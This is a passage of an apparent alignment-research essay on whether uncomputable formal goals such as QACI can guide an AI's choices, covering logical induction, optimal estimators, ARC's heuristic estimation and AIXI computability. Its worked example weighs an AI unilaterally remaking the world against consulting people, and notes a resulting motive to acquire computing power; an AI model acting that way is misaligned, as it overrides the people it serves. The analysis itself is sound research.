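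Philosophers also distinguish an objective from a subjective "ought". The objective one depends on the facts. *Subjective Normativity and Action Guidance* (2012) explains that the subjective one depends on the agent's beliefs or evidence about those facts, or on their probabilities. Suppose a security guard sees a plane hit his building and sends everyone down the stairs because he believes the elevators will fail. The elevators in fact keep running long enough for people to escape, but the stairs take too long and everyone dies. Objectively, he should have sent them to the elevators, but the stairs were the sensible choice given what he believed.

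An AI with an uncomputable goal would also have to act on its beliefs about that goal. Feldman's objection still applies if acting well on those beliefs requires calculating an exact expected value, which may also be impossible. The AI would then need a rougher way of choosing.

Christiano writes on Arbital that U′ only has to be as wise as the AI itself to guide the AI's decisions, which partly answers Lenman's worry. Suppose an action has a distant benefit that a person would discover only after a thousand years of reflection. That benefit cannot affect the AI's choice unless the AI can anticipate that the person would approve of the action. Consequences that the AI cannot anticipate at all therefore don't prevent it from choosing, although they may still make the choice a bad one.

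The comparison with ethics breaks down because a formal goal and a criterion of rightness have different purposes. A utilitarian can consistently believe that the criterion of rightness is true and that it has never helped anyone decide anything. Alignment researchers write a formal goal to make an AI act well, so they also need a decision procedure that the AI can carry out.

### Agents that do not contain their goal

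Computer scientists also distinguish a standard from a way of meeting it. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), begin with perfect rationality, which requires an agent to maximize expected utility at every instant. No such agent exists outside trivial environments, because computing which action to take requires time. A weaker standard, calculative rationality, requires only that an agent eventually return what would have been the right choice when it started thinking. A chess program can meet this standard even if it takes 10⁵⁰ times too long to choose a move.

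Another idea is to let the agent choose the best combination of thinking and acting. But choosing what to think about also takes time, and it is often harder than the original problem. Russell and Subramanian therefore ask which program a designer should install. A program is bounded-optimal if it does as well as any program could on the same machine and in the same environment:

l* = argmax V(l, M, E), over all programs l in L_M.

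Here M is the machine, L_M is the finite set of programs that it can run, E is the environment, and V measures how well things go when M runs a program l in E. "Argmax" means the program for which V is highest. V already reflects time spent thinking, because it depends on what happens while the agent is thinking and not acting.

The designer uses V to compare programs, but the programs need not contain V. At this stage Russell and Subramanian care about what an agent does, "not necessarily what it thinks". In their simple model of an automated mail-sorting facility, a program could sort the mail as well as the machine allows without containing any rule for scoring the facility's performance. This is a stronger separation than premise 2 needs, because the agent can do well by the standard without having any beliefs about it.

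Russell and Subramanian also give a reason to be careful with Orthogonal's starting point. They suspect, but say they have not proved, that simple designs that would be rational given enough time may be poor starting points for good agents with limited time. This is compatible with Orthogonal's position, because Orthogonal uses the unlimited oracle to test a goal, not as a design for an agent. But if the suspicion is correct, researchers cannot count on getting a good limited AI by cutting down the ideal one.

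On Arbital, Christiano similarly doubts that a superintelligent AI would simply calculate an expected value for every possible action and take the best, since it may also have to think about how to think. Maximizing E[U(w)] might still be a useful principle for organizing such a system. In that case, he says, it is unclear whether maximizing E[U′(a)] would be a satisfactory replacement.

Under bounded optimality, someone still has to evaluate the standard. The designer of a mail-sorting system can count letters to compare programs. Nobody can score candidate programs by Christiano's U or by the QACI formula, so a designer would have to estimate either one before using it as V. In the formal-goal plan, the designer instead gives the formula to the AI and relies on the AI to do the estimating.

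The argument therefore depends mostly on premise 4. The first two premises hold even for the instruction to enter the smaller prime factor, which nobody can follow, and people's existing beliefs settle only the easier comparisons. Defenders of a particular formula need to show that a particular AI, with the computing power it has when it starts to act, can connect the formula to people and rank the actions it will actually choose between. The AI's general intelligence makes this more likely but does not establish it.

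## Choosing actions from estimates of an uncomputed value

Decision theory has a standard rule for choosing under uncertainty, and an AI with an uncomputable goal could follow it. The AI considers several hypotheses about what the formula evaluates to and gives each one a probability. It then picks the action a with the highest expected score,

Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) · u(a, Hᵢ),

where P(Hᵢ) is the probability of hypothesis Hᵢ and u(a, Hᵢ) is the score of a if Hᵢ is true. The AI can calculate this sum without knowing which hypothesis is true. But it needs the probabilities, and it is much less clear how a reasoner with limited time should get them.

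### Consult or remake

Suppose an AI can either consult people and change things gradually, or remake the world at once according to its own theory of what they want. Hypothesis 1 is that the person in the formula would endorse this theory after reflection. Hypothesis 2 is that that person would reject it.

| Action | Score if hypothesis 1 is true | Score if hypothesis 2 is true | Expected score at 70% for hypothesis 1 | Expected score at 90% for hypothesis 1 |
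|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consult | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Remake | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.63 | 0.81 |

When hypothesis 1 is 70 percent probable, consulting has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.67, against 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 for remaking the world, so the AI consults. At 90 percent, it remakes the world. Remaking scores 0.2 more than consulting if hypothesis 1 is true and 0.6 less if hypothesis 2 is true, so the AI switches when hypothesis 1 is three times as probable as hypothesis 2, which is at 75 percent. An AI that acted only on the more probable hypothesis would remake the world at anything above 50 percent.

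The AI's choice depends only on how the expected scores rank, so overestimating every score by the same amount doesn't change it. The AI doesn't need a precise probability, since it will consult at anything below 75 percent. But it needs to know roughly how far apart the actions' scores are under each hypothesis. If remaking scored 0.5 under hypothesis 2 instead of 0, consulting would still be the better action under that hypothesis, yet at 70 percent remaking would have the higher expected score, 0.78 to 0.67.

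The same numbers give the value of learning which hypothesis is true before acting. An AI that assigns 70 percent probability to the first hypothesis, and could learn the truth first, would remake if the first were true and consult if the second were. Its expected score would be 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.81, which is 0.14 more than it gets by consulting now. It should therefore accept any delay or expense that lowers its expected score by less than 0.14, which also gives it a motive to acquire computing power.

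Less conclusive reasoning is worth less. Suppose the AI is now at 70 percent and expects another week of thought to leave it at either 90 percent or 10 percent. It should give the first outcome a 75 percent chance, because 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. At 90 percent it would remake, with an expected value of 0.81, and at 10 percent it would consult, with an expected value of 0.61. The weighted average is 0.76, compared with 0.67 for consulting now, so the week is worth 0.09. A week that could only move it to 65 or 74 percent would be worth nothing, because it would consult either way.

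### Why probability theory does not supply the 70 percent

Ordinary probability theory assigns every provable statement a probability of 1, so it can't represent uncertainty about a digit of π that no one has calculated. If the definitions in the formula settle hypothesis 1, the theory assigns it a probability of 1 or 0, even if the shortest proof is far too long to write out.

The theory allows intermediate probabilities for statements that nobody can prove or disprove from the axioms, and some claims about an uncomputable formula may be such statements. But this doesn't help much, because the AI would first have to know which claims those are.

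One classic argument for obeying probability theory is that a clever bookmaker can sell anyone who violates it a set of bets that is certain to lose money. This standard is far too strict for mathematical statements, because the bookmaker can win such bets just by knowing one logical fact that the customer doesn't. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore weakened the standard so that a reasoner only has to avoid unlimited losses to bettors who also have limited time to think.

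### Logical induction

Garrabrant and colleagues treat a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a mathematical statement pays $1 if the statement is true, so a price of 70 cents corresponds to a probability of 70 percent. Each day, a slow process of deduction proves new theorems and the reasoner sets new prices. Traders are programs that use past prices to decide what to buy and sell.

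Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents forever and a trader bought one share a day. Once the deductive process had proved the statement, every share would be worth $1, and the trader would gain another 50 cents each day without limit. It could never lose more than it spent before the proof arrived. Garrabrant and colleagues say that a trader exploits the market when its possible losses are limited but its possible gains are not. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) summarizes the logical induction criterion as roughly the requirement that no polynomial-time trading strategy with finite risk tolerance can earn unbounded profits. A market that meets the criterion is a logical inductor.

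"Logical Induction" (2016) proves that a computable logical inductor exists for any deductive process. For any single trader, there are prices at which it cannot profit. The algorithm combines more and more traders into one large trader and searches each day for prices at which that trader cannot profit.

The search only works if trades change smoothly as prices change. For example, a statement could be true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. A trader that bought at any price below 50 cents and sold at any price from 50 cents up would trade at every price, so the search would fail. If its orders shrink gradually as the price approaches 50 cents, there is a price at which it does not trade. An AI with Christiano's 2012 goal could face statements like this one, because the people inside the imaginary computer may simulate the AI and choose U according to what it believes.

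Logical inductors can learn about computations that are too long to run. Suppose a program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input n, but nobody can prove this in general. Running the program proves it for a particular n, but the running time grows enormously with n. For all large enough n, a logical inductor will, by day n, give a probability close to 1 to the statement "the program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on input n", however long the run would take. If it kept underpricing these statements, a trader could repeatedly buy them at a low price and collect the money once they were proved. The inductor also learns to give the three possible outputs probabilities that add up to about 1, long before it can determine which output is correct. And if programs that halt can be generated efficiently, it learns to give a high probability to their halting.

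An AI that reasoned like this would have many of the beliefs it needs about a formal goal. Its probabilities for hypotheses 1 and 2 would come to add up to 1 and be consistent with any logical connections it could find between the person's verdict and other questions. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the learning process to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who had more and more reason to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas as he verified others. But the deductive process will probably never settle even one interesting verdict of an idealized reflection, so the AI would have to learn from questions it hopes are similar.

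Even when proofs do arrive, the guarantees hold only in the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one even if someone replaces its prices on finitely many days, for example by ruining all of its beliefs on day 23. If the AI has to choose between consulting and remaking the world on that day, and the price of hypothesis 1 is $1 for no good reason, it will remake the world. Its beliefs may be excellent from day 24 onward, but an AI like the one in QACI, which takes one action and halts, never gets to use them. The known bounds on how quickly the beliefs improve are poor. The algorithm also doesn't choose which questions to work on, so it could spend years on digits of π before it considered hypothesis 1.

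### The best estimate in limited time

A different standard is the most accurate estimate that any fast program could produce. Kosoy (2016) introduces it with a bet in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*. A car passes with the licence plate 7614829, and a friend offers ten to one that the number is composite. About 6 percent of numbers of that size are prime. This one is odd, which doubles the chance, and not divisible by 3 or 5, which multiplies it by 3/2 and 5/4. The result is about 22 percent, or nearer 24 without the rounding. At ten to one, the bet is worth taking if the chance is above 9 percent. It was therefore a good bet given the estimate, even though it loses because the number is 271 × 28,099.

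To make this precise, Kosoy takes a yes-or-no question with a probability distribution over its possible inputs x. Let f(x) be 1 if the right answer is yes and 0 if it is no. A polynomial-time program P is an optimal estimator if every other polynomial-time program Q satisfies

E[(P(x) − f(x))²] ≤ E[(Q(x) − f(x))²] + ε,

where E is the average over the inputs and ε becomes negligible as the problems get larger. Under some further conditions these estimates are well calibrated, so that if P gives many inputs a probability between 60 and 70 percent, the answer is yes for about that share of them. They also behave like ordinary probabilities in other ways, for example when someone adds the probabilities of two events that exclude each other.

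An optimal estimate can still be uninformative. If certain widely assumed kinds of cryptography are possible, then for some questions the optimal estimator gives 50 percent every time. In the example above, an AI with that estimate would consult, by 0.65 to 0.45. That may well be the sensible choice, but it is based entirely on the scores, not on any knowledge of what the person would conclude.

Kosoy proves that one kind of optimal estimator exists for arbitrary problems, which would include uncomputable ones. In the proof, the estimator receives a short string of advice for each problem size, and this advice contains the best program of limited length and running time. The proof doesn't require anyone to know how to find that program, which is also the difficulty with the trivial program that prints an AI's best action.

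Another of Kosoy's theorems gives a method of finding the program when someone can efficiently generate sample questions together with roughly unbiased estimates of their answers. The estimator tries every program up to a certain length on the samples and uses the one with the smallest squared error. This is far too slow in practice, but it resembles ordinary machine learning, which also fits a program to examples. For the consult-or-remake choice, the examples would have to be questions paired with verdicts reached after centuries of reflection. People can supply verdicts reached after an afternoon of reflection, but an AI trained on those would be estimating something else, unless there were a reason to think that the longer reflection would agree.

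### Estimates from the structure of a problem

Mathematicians often estimate quantities for which they have no examples. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) studies a common method, which is to treat two quantities as unrelated until someone finds a connection. The default estimate of E[XY] is then E[X] · E[Y].

The definition of SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles data into 256 bits, determines whether any 256-bit input produces 256 zeros, but there are far too many inputs to check. We can still estimate the probability that one exists. If the outputs behave like independent coin tosses, each of the 2²⁵⁶ inputs has a 2⁻²⁵⁶ chance of producing 256 zeros, and the probability that at least one does is about 1 − 1/e, or 63 percent.

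Heuristic reasoning suits a formal goal better than logical induction does, because it doesn't need a record of earlier answers. Christiano and colleagues point out that a logical inductor would not change its probability for a conjecture in response to a good heuristic argument until such arguments had made successful predictions. They hope to find a heuristic estimator, a program that would take a quantity and a set of arguments and immediately return a best guess.

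An estimate based on the presumption of independence can be badly wrong if there is a connection that nobody has noticed. The presumption gives an estimate of about N/(ln N)² numbers x below N for which x and x + 2 are both prime, and with a correction of about 30 percent this seems to be right. However, 2 and 3 are the only consecutive numbers that are both prime, since one of any two consecutive numbers is even, while the same reasoning predicts with probability 1 that x and x + 1 are both prime for infinitely many x.

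Errors like this also occur in very small problems. Christiano and colleagues describe a circuit with three input bits that outputs 1 when exactly one of two AND gates is on. A simple estimator gives each gate a 3/8 chance of being on and treats the gates as independent, so it estimates the chance that the circuit outputs 1 as 30/64, or 47 percent. But the gates share an input, and the true chance is 25 percent. Their more sophisticated estimator can track such correlations, but it often returns probability estimates below 0 or above 1.

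They list six properties that a good estimator should have. For example, an irrelevant or repeated argument should not change its estimates. They knew of no estimator with all six. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) develops the further requirement that an estimator be unable to predict its own errors. An AI that assigns a claim a probability of 70 percent, but expects to assign it 80 percent on average after another week of thought, violates this requirement and should move to 80 percent now.

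Even a perfect estimator's estimate could become less accurate when it learns something true. Suppose A, B and C are each either +1 or −1, with no reason to expect one value more than the other. The best estimate of A + B + C is 0. If someone then proves that A = 1, the estimate rises to 1, but B and C may both be −1, which would make the sum −1 and the new estimate further off. Similarly, a valid argument could raise an AI's confidence in hypothesis 1 from 70 to 90 percent when hypothesis 2 is true, and the AI would then choose to remake the world. Christiano and colleagues expect that a deliberate search for misleading arguments will usually find some.

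### Predicting a network without running it

Christiano, Neyman and Xu wrote their paper at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which has since tried the approach on neural networks. Eric Neyman's *ARC progress update* (2025) describes a new and more concrete aim, which is to understand a network's outputs better than is possible by running it on random inputs. ARC's researchers conjecture that this is always possible in principle. Jacob Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation* presents the idea that an algorithm that uses the structure of a problem should be able to estimate anything random sampling can, at least as well. For example, it should be possible to estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another without having them play.

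Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) did this for a simple case in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a basic neural network in which each layer multiplies a list of n numbers by a table of weights and then applies a fixed function to each result. The researchers chose the weights at random, without training, and estimated the network's average output over random inputs drawn from a bell curve.

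The method starts from a description of all the inputs together and calculates how each layer changes that description, without running the network on any input. The description consists of cumulants, which are numbers that summarize the shape of a distribution. First-order cumulants are averages, second-order cumulants measure how much quantities vary and how they vary together, and higher-order cumulants measure departures from a bell curve. The method uses an exact rule to calculate how multiplying by the weights changes the cumulants. For the fixed function, it uses a series and drops the later terms. If it tracks cumulants up to order K, its mean squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ as the network gets wider.

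Wu and colleagues prove that, for networks of a fixed depth whose fixed function is a polynomial, the best version needs about n times less computation than sampling to reach the same small error. They also tested it on networks of width 256 with a more common function, using about 17 billion random samples to establish the right answers. With the same computing budget, its error was around 1,000 times smaller than sampling's for networks with two hidden layers, and roughly 10 to 100 times smaller for networks with four.

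The new method did especially well on rare events. With a budget comparable to 5,695 samples, sampling is useless for an event that happens once in half a million runs, because the samples will most likely include no instances of it. The new method estimated probabilities of about that size to within 30 percent. This accuracy matters for an AI's choices because a small chance of a terrible outcome can determine which action is best.

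With eight hidden layers, the most elaborate versions did worse than sampling, although the theory predicts that they would do better again in wider networks. When the researchers removed two corrections for cumulants in which the same neuron appears more than once, the error stopped shrinking as networks got wider. They also used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another, but this was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. Measured in running time instead of arithmetic operations, the method is often slower than sampling because nobody has seriously optimized the code.

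The main limitation is that the weights are random. According to *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), training can make particular high-order departures from a bell curve important, and the method would need some kind of advice about which ones to track. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* reports extending the techniques to other problems, including counting the solutions of random logical formulas, but those problems are random too. ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* says the programme still needs, among other things, tools for finding structure in trained weights and a way to handle real-world inputs.

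Evolution and a lifetime of learning shape a person's brain, so it is much more like a trained network than a random one. A century of reflection is also a very long chain of steps, and ARC's method already had trouble with eight layers. But nobody can run Christiano's formula or QACI even once, so an AI pursuing either would only need estimates accurate enough to choose between actions, not estimates more accurate than sampling.

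### How much support the theory gives

The theory supports Leake's defence of guessing on one point. A reasoner can have sensible probabilities for the result of a calculation it will never finish, and can improve them by thinking, so the claim that an uncomputed value gives an AI nothing to reason with is wrong.

But the AI's probability for hypothesis 1 also has to be on the right side of the threshold, whether that is 75 percent or another number, when the AI acts. None of these theorems limits how wrong that probability could be on a given day. Some quantities may be impossible to estimate well by any method, and an AI that compares thousands of actions will tend to choose ones it has overrated.

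The better evidence that guesses can be good is still that people and language models routinely predict what someone would think. That is probably enough where the scores are far apart, as with torture. It is also enough for consulting, in a sense, since an AI that estimates 70 percent when the evidence justifies only 40 will still consult. If it estimates 80 percent on the same evidence, it will remake the world, and its expected score will be 0.36 instead of the 0.64 it would get by consulting.

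## Which uncomputable goals can be approximated

The prime number theorem gives roughly the first thirty digits of the number of primes below N = 2^(2¹⁰⁰), but nobody knows a feasible way to tell whether that count is odd or even. The theorem puts the count near N/ln N. Since ln N is about 8.8 × 10²⁹, about one in every 8.8 × 10²⁹ numbers below N is prime.

Mathematicians have better methods than listing the primes. *Faster enumeration of primes* (2026) cites one that counts the primes below N exactly in roughly √N steps. *Deterministic methods to find primes* (Tao, Croot and Helfgott, 2010) gives a slightly faster way to tell whether a short interval near N contains an odd number of primes. The purpose is to find a prime by repeated halving, since if an interval contains an odd number of primes, so does exactly one of its halves. For N = 2^(2¹⁰⁰), however, √N has about 2 × 10²⁹ digits.

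The size of the count is easy to estimate because it is a total over a vast number of candidates, whose irregularities mostly cancel out. This doesn't help with parity, which one prime more or fewer reverses. Suppose an AI should press a button if fewer than one number in 10²⁹ below N is prime. It can press with near certainty of being right. If it should press only when the count is odd, the same thirty digits are useless, and it can do no better than chance.

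Counting the primes below a very large number is computable but intractable, though the count can be estimated. Some uncomputable values can also be estimated, so an AI may be able to estimate what it needs to know about a goal even if the goal is uncomputable.

### Guesses that settle

A value is computable from below if some program produces guesses that never decrease and approach the value. The simplicity prior M(x) is an example. A program can run all other programs side by side and add the weight 2⁻ᴸ whenever one of length L produces output that begins with x. The total climbs toward M(x), but no one ever knows how much weight is still to come.

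Limit-computability requires less, because the guesses may go down as well as up. The probability that the next bit is 1, given the data x, is the weight of x followed by 1, divided by the weight of x. The program's estimates of both weights can only rise as it finds more of each total, but their ratio can move either way. For example, estimates of 0.020 and 0.025 give a guess of 80 percent. If they later rise to 0.021 and 0.035, the guess drops to 60 percent, and at 0.034 and 0.048 it rises to 71 percent.

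Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, compare limit-computability to an anytime algorithm, which someone can interrupt at any moment for a preliminary answer. The answer will be close to correct if the algorithm has run long enough, but nobody knows how long that is. They argue that any ideal of a perfect agent should at least be limit-computable, since otherwise it would be useless for guiding practical research. An AI that has to act by a deadline also needs good guesses by then, which limit-computability doesn't guarantee.

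### How many halting questions are easy

Finding the parity of the prime count is hopeless, but another question with only two possible answers, whether a program halts, is easy in nearly all cases for one common type of machine. *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one* (Hamkins and Miasnikov, 2013) shows this for Turing machines whose tape has a left end but no right end. A program for such a machine is a table of instructions for n internal states. Whenever a program enters a new state, half of all possible tables send the head left and half send it right, so the head moves like a random walk. A random walk eventually steps off the left end with probability 1, and in a large program this usually happens before any state repeats. Simulating a program for n steps therefore shows whether it halts in a share of cases that approaches 100 percent as n grows.

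*Universality and Almost Decidability* (2015) calls a problem almost decidable if its undecidable part fits into a vanishingly small share of the cases. Hamkins and Miasnikov's test mostly settles programs that crash before doing anything of interest. Their proof also fails if the tape is endless in both directions. For such machines, they could settle only the 13.5 percent of programs that contain no instruction to halt. They also caution that, in programming languages, almost every program would be trivial if files with syntax errors counted as programs.

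Programming languages that waste less space give the opposite result. In *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited*, Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen (2015) consider optimal languages, in which the shortest program for any string is at most a fixed number of bits longer than in any other language. For every algorithm that tries to decide halting in such a language, the share of programs on which it gives a wrong answer or none stays above some positive level, however long the programs become. Letting the algorithm toss coins doesn't change this. For any chosen level above zero, some algorithm has a failure rate below it at infinitely many program lengths, but no algorithm makes the rate approach zero as programs get longer.

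The proof uses the number of halting programs of up to n bits, which has no description much shorter than n bits. If an algorithm failed on only a 2⁻ᵈ share of these programs, its answers would give the number to within about 2ⁿ⁻ᵈ. Another n − d bits would correct this estimate. The number would then have a description of about n − d bits, which is impossible once d is large.

Gregory Chaitin's Omega combines all these halting questions into one number, the probability that a program halts if coin tosses determine its bits. In a language where no program is the beginning of another, Omega is the sum of 2⁻ᴸ over all programs that halt, where L is a program's length in bits. Omega is computable from below, because a program can run all the others side by side and add 2⁻ᴸ for each one when it halts.

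Someone who knew the first n bits of Omega could wait until the running total of halted programs' weights agreed with those bits. Any program of at most n bits that was still running would then never halt, because its weight would push the total too high. So the first n bits are enough to determine which programs of up to n bits halt. Chaitin proved that a program of n bits can determine only n bits of Omega, give or take a constant. A short program can still approach Omega from below, because none of the bits in its estimates has to be final.

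### AIXI and nearly optimal agents

A goal that guides action also involves planning, which can make it harder to approximate. AIXI, an idealized agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, considers every computable environment, weighted by simplicity, and chooses the actions with the highest expected total reward.

No version of AIXI is computable. If one were, some environment could simulate it, give no reward while the agent did what AIXI would do, and give the maximum reward forever once the agent did anything else. AIXI's expected reward from its own choices would fall toward zero. But AIXI would still give this environment some weight, so deviating would have a higher expected reward, which contradicts the assumption that AIXI chooses optimally.

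By default AIXI is not limit-computable either, and Leike and Hutter trace this to two causes. The first is that a program whose guesses settle can eventually determine which of two unequal values is larger, but may never determine that two values are exactly equal. Breaking ties by a fixed rule requires detecting equality, but doing well does not, since tied actions are equally good. Leike and Hutter therefore consider nearly optimal agents, whose expected reward is always within a small margin of the best.

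The second cause is that the original definition of reward over an unlimited future counts only histories that never end. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and then the environment ends, while another gives 0.01 and the environment continues forever with no further reward. Under the original definition, the agent chooses the second action. If the definition instead counts every reward the agent receives, the agent chooses the first, and a nearly optimal AIXI becomes limit-computable even with an unlimited future. With a fixed finite lifetime, a nearly optimal AIXI is limit-computable under either definition.

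These results support the defenders of formal goals on one point, because an ideal can be uncomputable partly due to a distinction that doesn't affect how well the agent does. But even a nearly optimal AIXI is uncomputable for some choices of universal machine, because it has to use the simplicity prior to learn which environment it is in. If the agent knows its environment, and that environment is certain never to end, a nearly optimal agent is fully computable.

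AIXI maximizes a reward that it receives from outside, whereas a formal goal defines its own standard. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, extend AIXI to utility functions that assign a number to the agent's whole history of actions and observations. They require the utility function to be continuous, meaning that a long enough beginning of a history fixes its utility almost exactly, whatever comes later. Without continuity, there may be no best course of action. Suppose an agent gets a utility of 1 − 1/t for first pressing a button at time t, and zero if it never presses it. The agent should press eventually, but pressing one step later would always be better.

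Wyeth and Hutter prove that if the utility function is continuous, computable from below, and never negative, the value of the best policy is also computable from below. Some programs in the simplicity prior stop making predictions partway through a history, and the proof relies on a pessimistic rule that treats their remaining probability as if the worst continuation followed. If the agent instead regards the end of predictions as its own death, and some rewards are negative, the value may no longer be computable from below. Wyeth and Hutter are unsure that ignorance justifies such pessimism, though it makes the mathematics easier.

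The theorem doesn't directly cover Christiano's U or QACI. It assumes that some program can approximate the utility of each history from below, but whether any program can do this for an idealized verdict is the point in dispute. The theorem also concerns the agent's own history, while QACI scores an action by what somebody would have written in an altered past.

### Whether approximations inherit the merits of an ideal

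Ray Solomonoff knew his prior was uncomputable but didn't regard this as a fatal defect. He wrote in 1997 that it could serve as a kind of "gold standard" for systems that learn from data. An ideal can guide research even if nobody can build it, as long as better approximations have more of its good properties.

A universal method of prediction should be computable, and it should eventually detect every computable pattern. In a 1963 critique of Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic, Hilary Putnam showed that no method can meet both requirements. His proof uses a sequence that always goes against the method's predictions, the same kind of sequence that shows the simplicity prior to be uncomputable. The sequence can be simple. An endless row of zeros is enough for a predictor that always gives both bits a probability of 50 percent.

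Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, considers two things that "universal" could mean. A predictor might learn every sequence that a computable process could generate, but then its success depends on nature being computable. Or it might do about as well as any predictor that people could build, whatever nature is like. A weighted mixture of all computable predictors achieves the second aim remarkably well. If a predictor starts with a weight of 1/1000 in the mixture, the mixture's total loss never exceeds that predictor's by more than about 10 bits, on any sequence of any length. (A prediction that gave the actual outcome a probability p costs −log₂ p bits, so a prediction of 50 percent costs one bit.)

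The mixture is uncomputable, so nobody could build this predictor. Solomonoff and Leonid Levin tried to avoid the conflict by including predictors that may stop predicting. Sterkenburg considers this attempt unsuccessful.

Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, argues that two standard defences of the simplicity prior undermine each other. A program's length depends on the programming language. In a natural one, a program that prints zeros forever is shorter than one that prints ten zeros and then ones, but a contrived language can reverse this. Defenders reply that the choice of language matters less as evidence accumulates, because any two simplicity priors almost certainly converge. When critics object that these priors are uncomputable, defenders reply that people can use computable approximations.

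Computable approximations of the simplicity prior need not converge with one another. By Putnam's argument, every computable probability distribution gives zero probability to some computable sequence, and two approximations may rule out different ones. Neth cites a theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart which implies that such approximations may even move toward complete disagreement when updated on the same evidence. Researchers could restrict themselves to approximations that rule out the same sequences, but they would then be assuming in advance that certain computable patterns never occur. The simplicity prior was attractive because it avoided such assumptions.

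One reply is that a reasoner's real probabilities are Solomonoff's, and it uses the approximations only as tools for estimating them. Neth grants that this would solve the problem, but doubts that a physical agent can have an uncomputable prior, since it seems able to represent and act on only a computable one.

A formal goal avoids Neth's doubt. QACI puts the simplicity prior in the goal, so the AI can have ordinary computable beliefs about that prior, just as a person can have beliefs about how many primes are below a large number without counting them. Two AIs with the same formula may disagree about its value, but then at least one of them is wrong.

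Convergence helps QACI less than it helps Solomonoff induction, because QACI's formula contains fixed observation blobs and no endless stream of later evidence to reduce the effect of the programming language. Whoever completes the formula still has to choose a measure of simplicity. If translating between two languages takes 200 bits, the relative weights of two hypotheses could differ between the languages by a factor of 2²⁰⁰ or more. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) shows that AIXI's score on a standard measure of intelligence can be arbitrarily close to the minimum under one choice of prior, while any computable policy can score close to the maximum under another. A contrived language would make QACI a different goal, and better estimation would not correct this.

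Putnam's sequence also matters more if something in the world has a reason to produce it. A time-limited approximation may do very well when nothing is trying to outguess it. But the people inside Christiano's imaginary computer could make U depend on the AI's own prediction of U, and a rival AI forging answers for QACI would have a reason to exploit anything the estimator misses.

### Preferences that do not start from complete worlds

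In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020), Abram Demski argues against the assumption, behind much of this discussion, that a rational agent's preferences must come from a computable function that assigns a number to each complete world.

His example is an agent that wants someone to press a button, no matter when. Its utility is 1 if this happens and 0 if it never does. No program can calculate this from the complete history of an endless world, because however many steps pass without a press, one may still come. Yet the preference is easy to understand, and the agent can satisfy it by pressing the button now. The utility is computable from below, since a program can output 0 until a press occurs and then switch to 1. But the utility isn't continuous, so Wyeth and Hutter's theorem does not cover it.

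Demski prefers a framework by Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, in which an agent assigns values directly to events such as "I press the button today". These values have to fit together. If two events A and B exclude each other, for example, the value of "A or B" must be the average of their values, weighted by their probabilities:

V(A or B) = [P(A) · V(A) + P(B) · V(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

The agent can revise these values as it thinks, much as a logical inductor revises its prices, and it never has to calculate the value of a complete world. This is a good answer to the claim that an agent must be able to compute a utility function to have coherent preferences.

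Demski's account is less of an answer to the computability objection for a formal goal. In that account, the agent's values for events are its preferences, so they don't have to match anything else. But an AI with Christiano's goal has to form values that match what the person in the formula would conclude. It could value "I consult" and "I remake the world" coherently and still rank them in the wrong order.

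### Size and parity in the two formulas

One way to tell whether part of a formal goal can be approximated, as the size of the prime count can, is to ask whether a small change in the calculation could reverse the ranking the AI needs. QACI's averaging limits the effect of small changes. If all the scoring functions give numbers between 0 and 1, replacing 1 percent of the weighted answers changes each action's score by at most 0.01. If consulting people scores 0.67 and remaking the world scores 0.63, reversing their order would require replacing at least 2 percent of the weighted answers.

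In many cases, searching for blobs is also like estimating a size. If each extra bit halves a location's weight, a location that needs 100 more bits than another has about 10⁻³⁰ of the other's weight, so the AI can usually ignore it without knowing the exact length of the shortest program for either location.

The answers themselves are more delicate, because each is an expression in a formal language, where one wrong symbol can change the whole meaning. Suppose an answer passes through a thousand repeated days, and each day has a 1 in 1,000 chance of introducing an error that changes the final scoring function. Only about 37 percent of such chains would be free of such errors. The average may still favour the right action if the errors tend to cancel out, but it may not if the same error keeps recurring.

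QACI requires the programs that locate blobs to halt on every possible input, and this requirement is not even limit-computable. An AI can test a candidate program on more and more inputs, but it can never observe that a run will go on forever, and there is always another input to test. No program can produce guesses that eventually settle on the right answer for every candidate. A similar restriction has the same effect on the simplicity prior. Leike's thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows that the prior is limit-computable in its usual form but not in a version that excludes programs whose output stops.

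QACI requires both programs in a pair to halt on every blob, but this may not make its scores much harder to approximate. Each weight depends on running the two programs on a limited set of blobs. If a pair halts on all of those but not on some others, adding a time limit can make it halt on every blob. The time limit usually adds only a few bits, so the new pair will have a similar weight. An AI could probably ignore the requirement and get almost the same scores.

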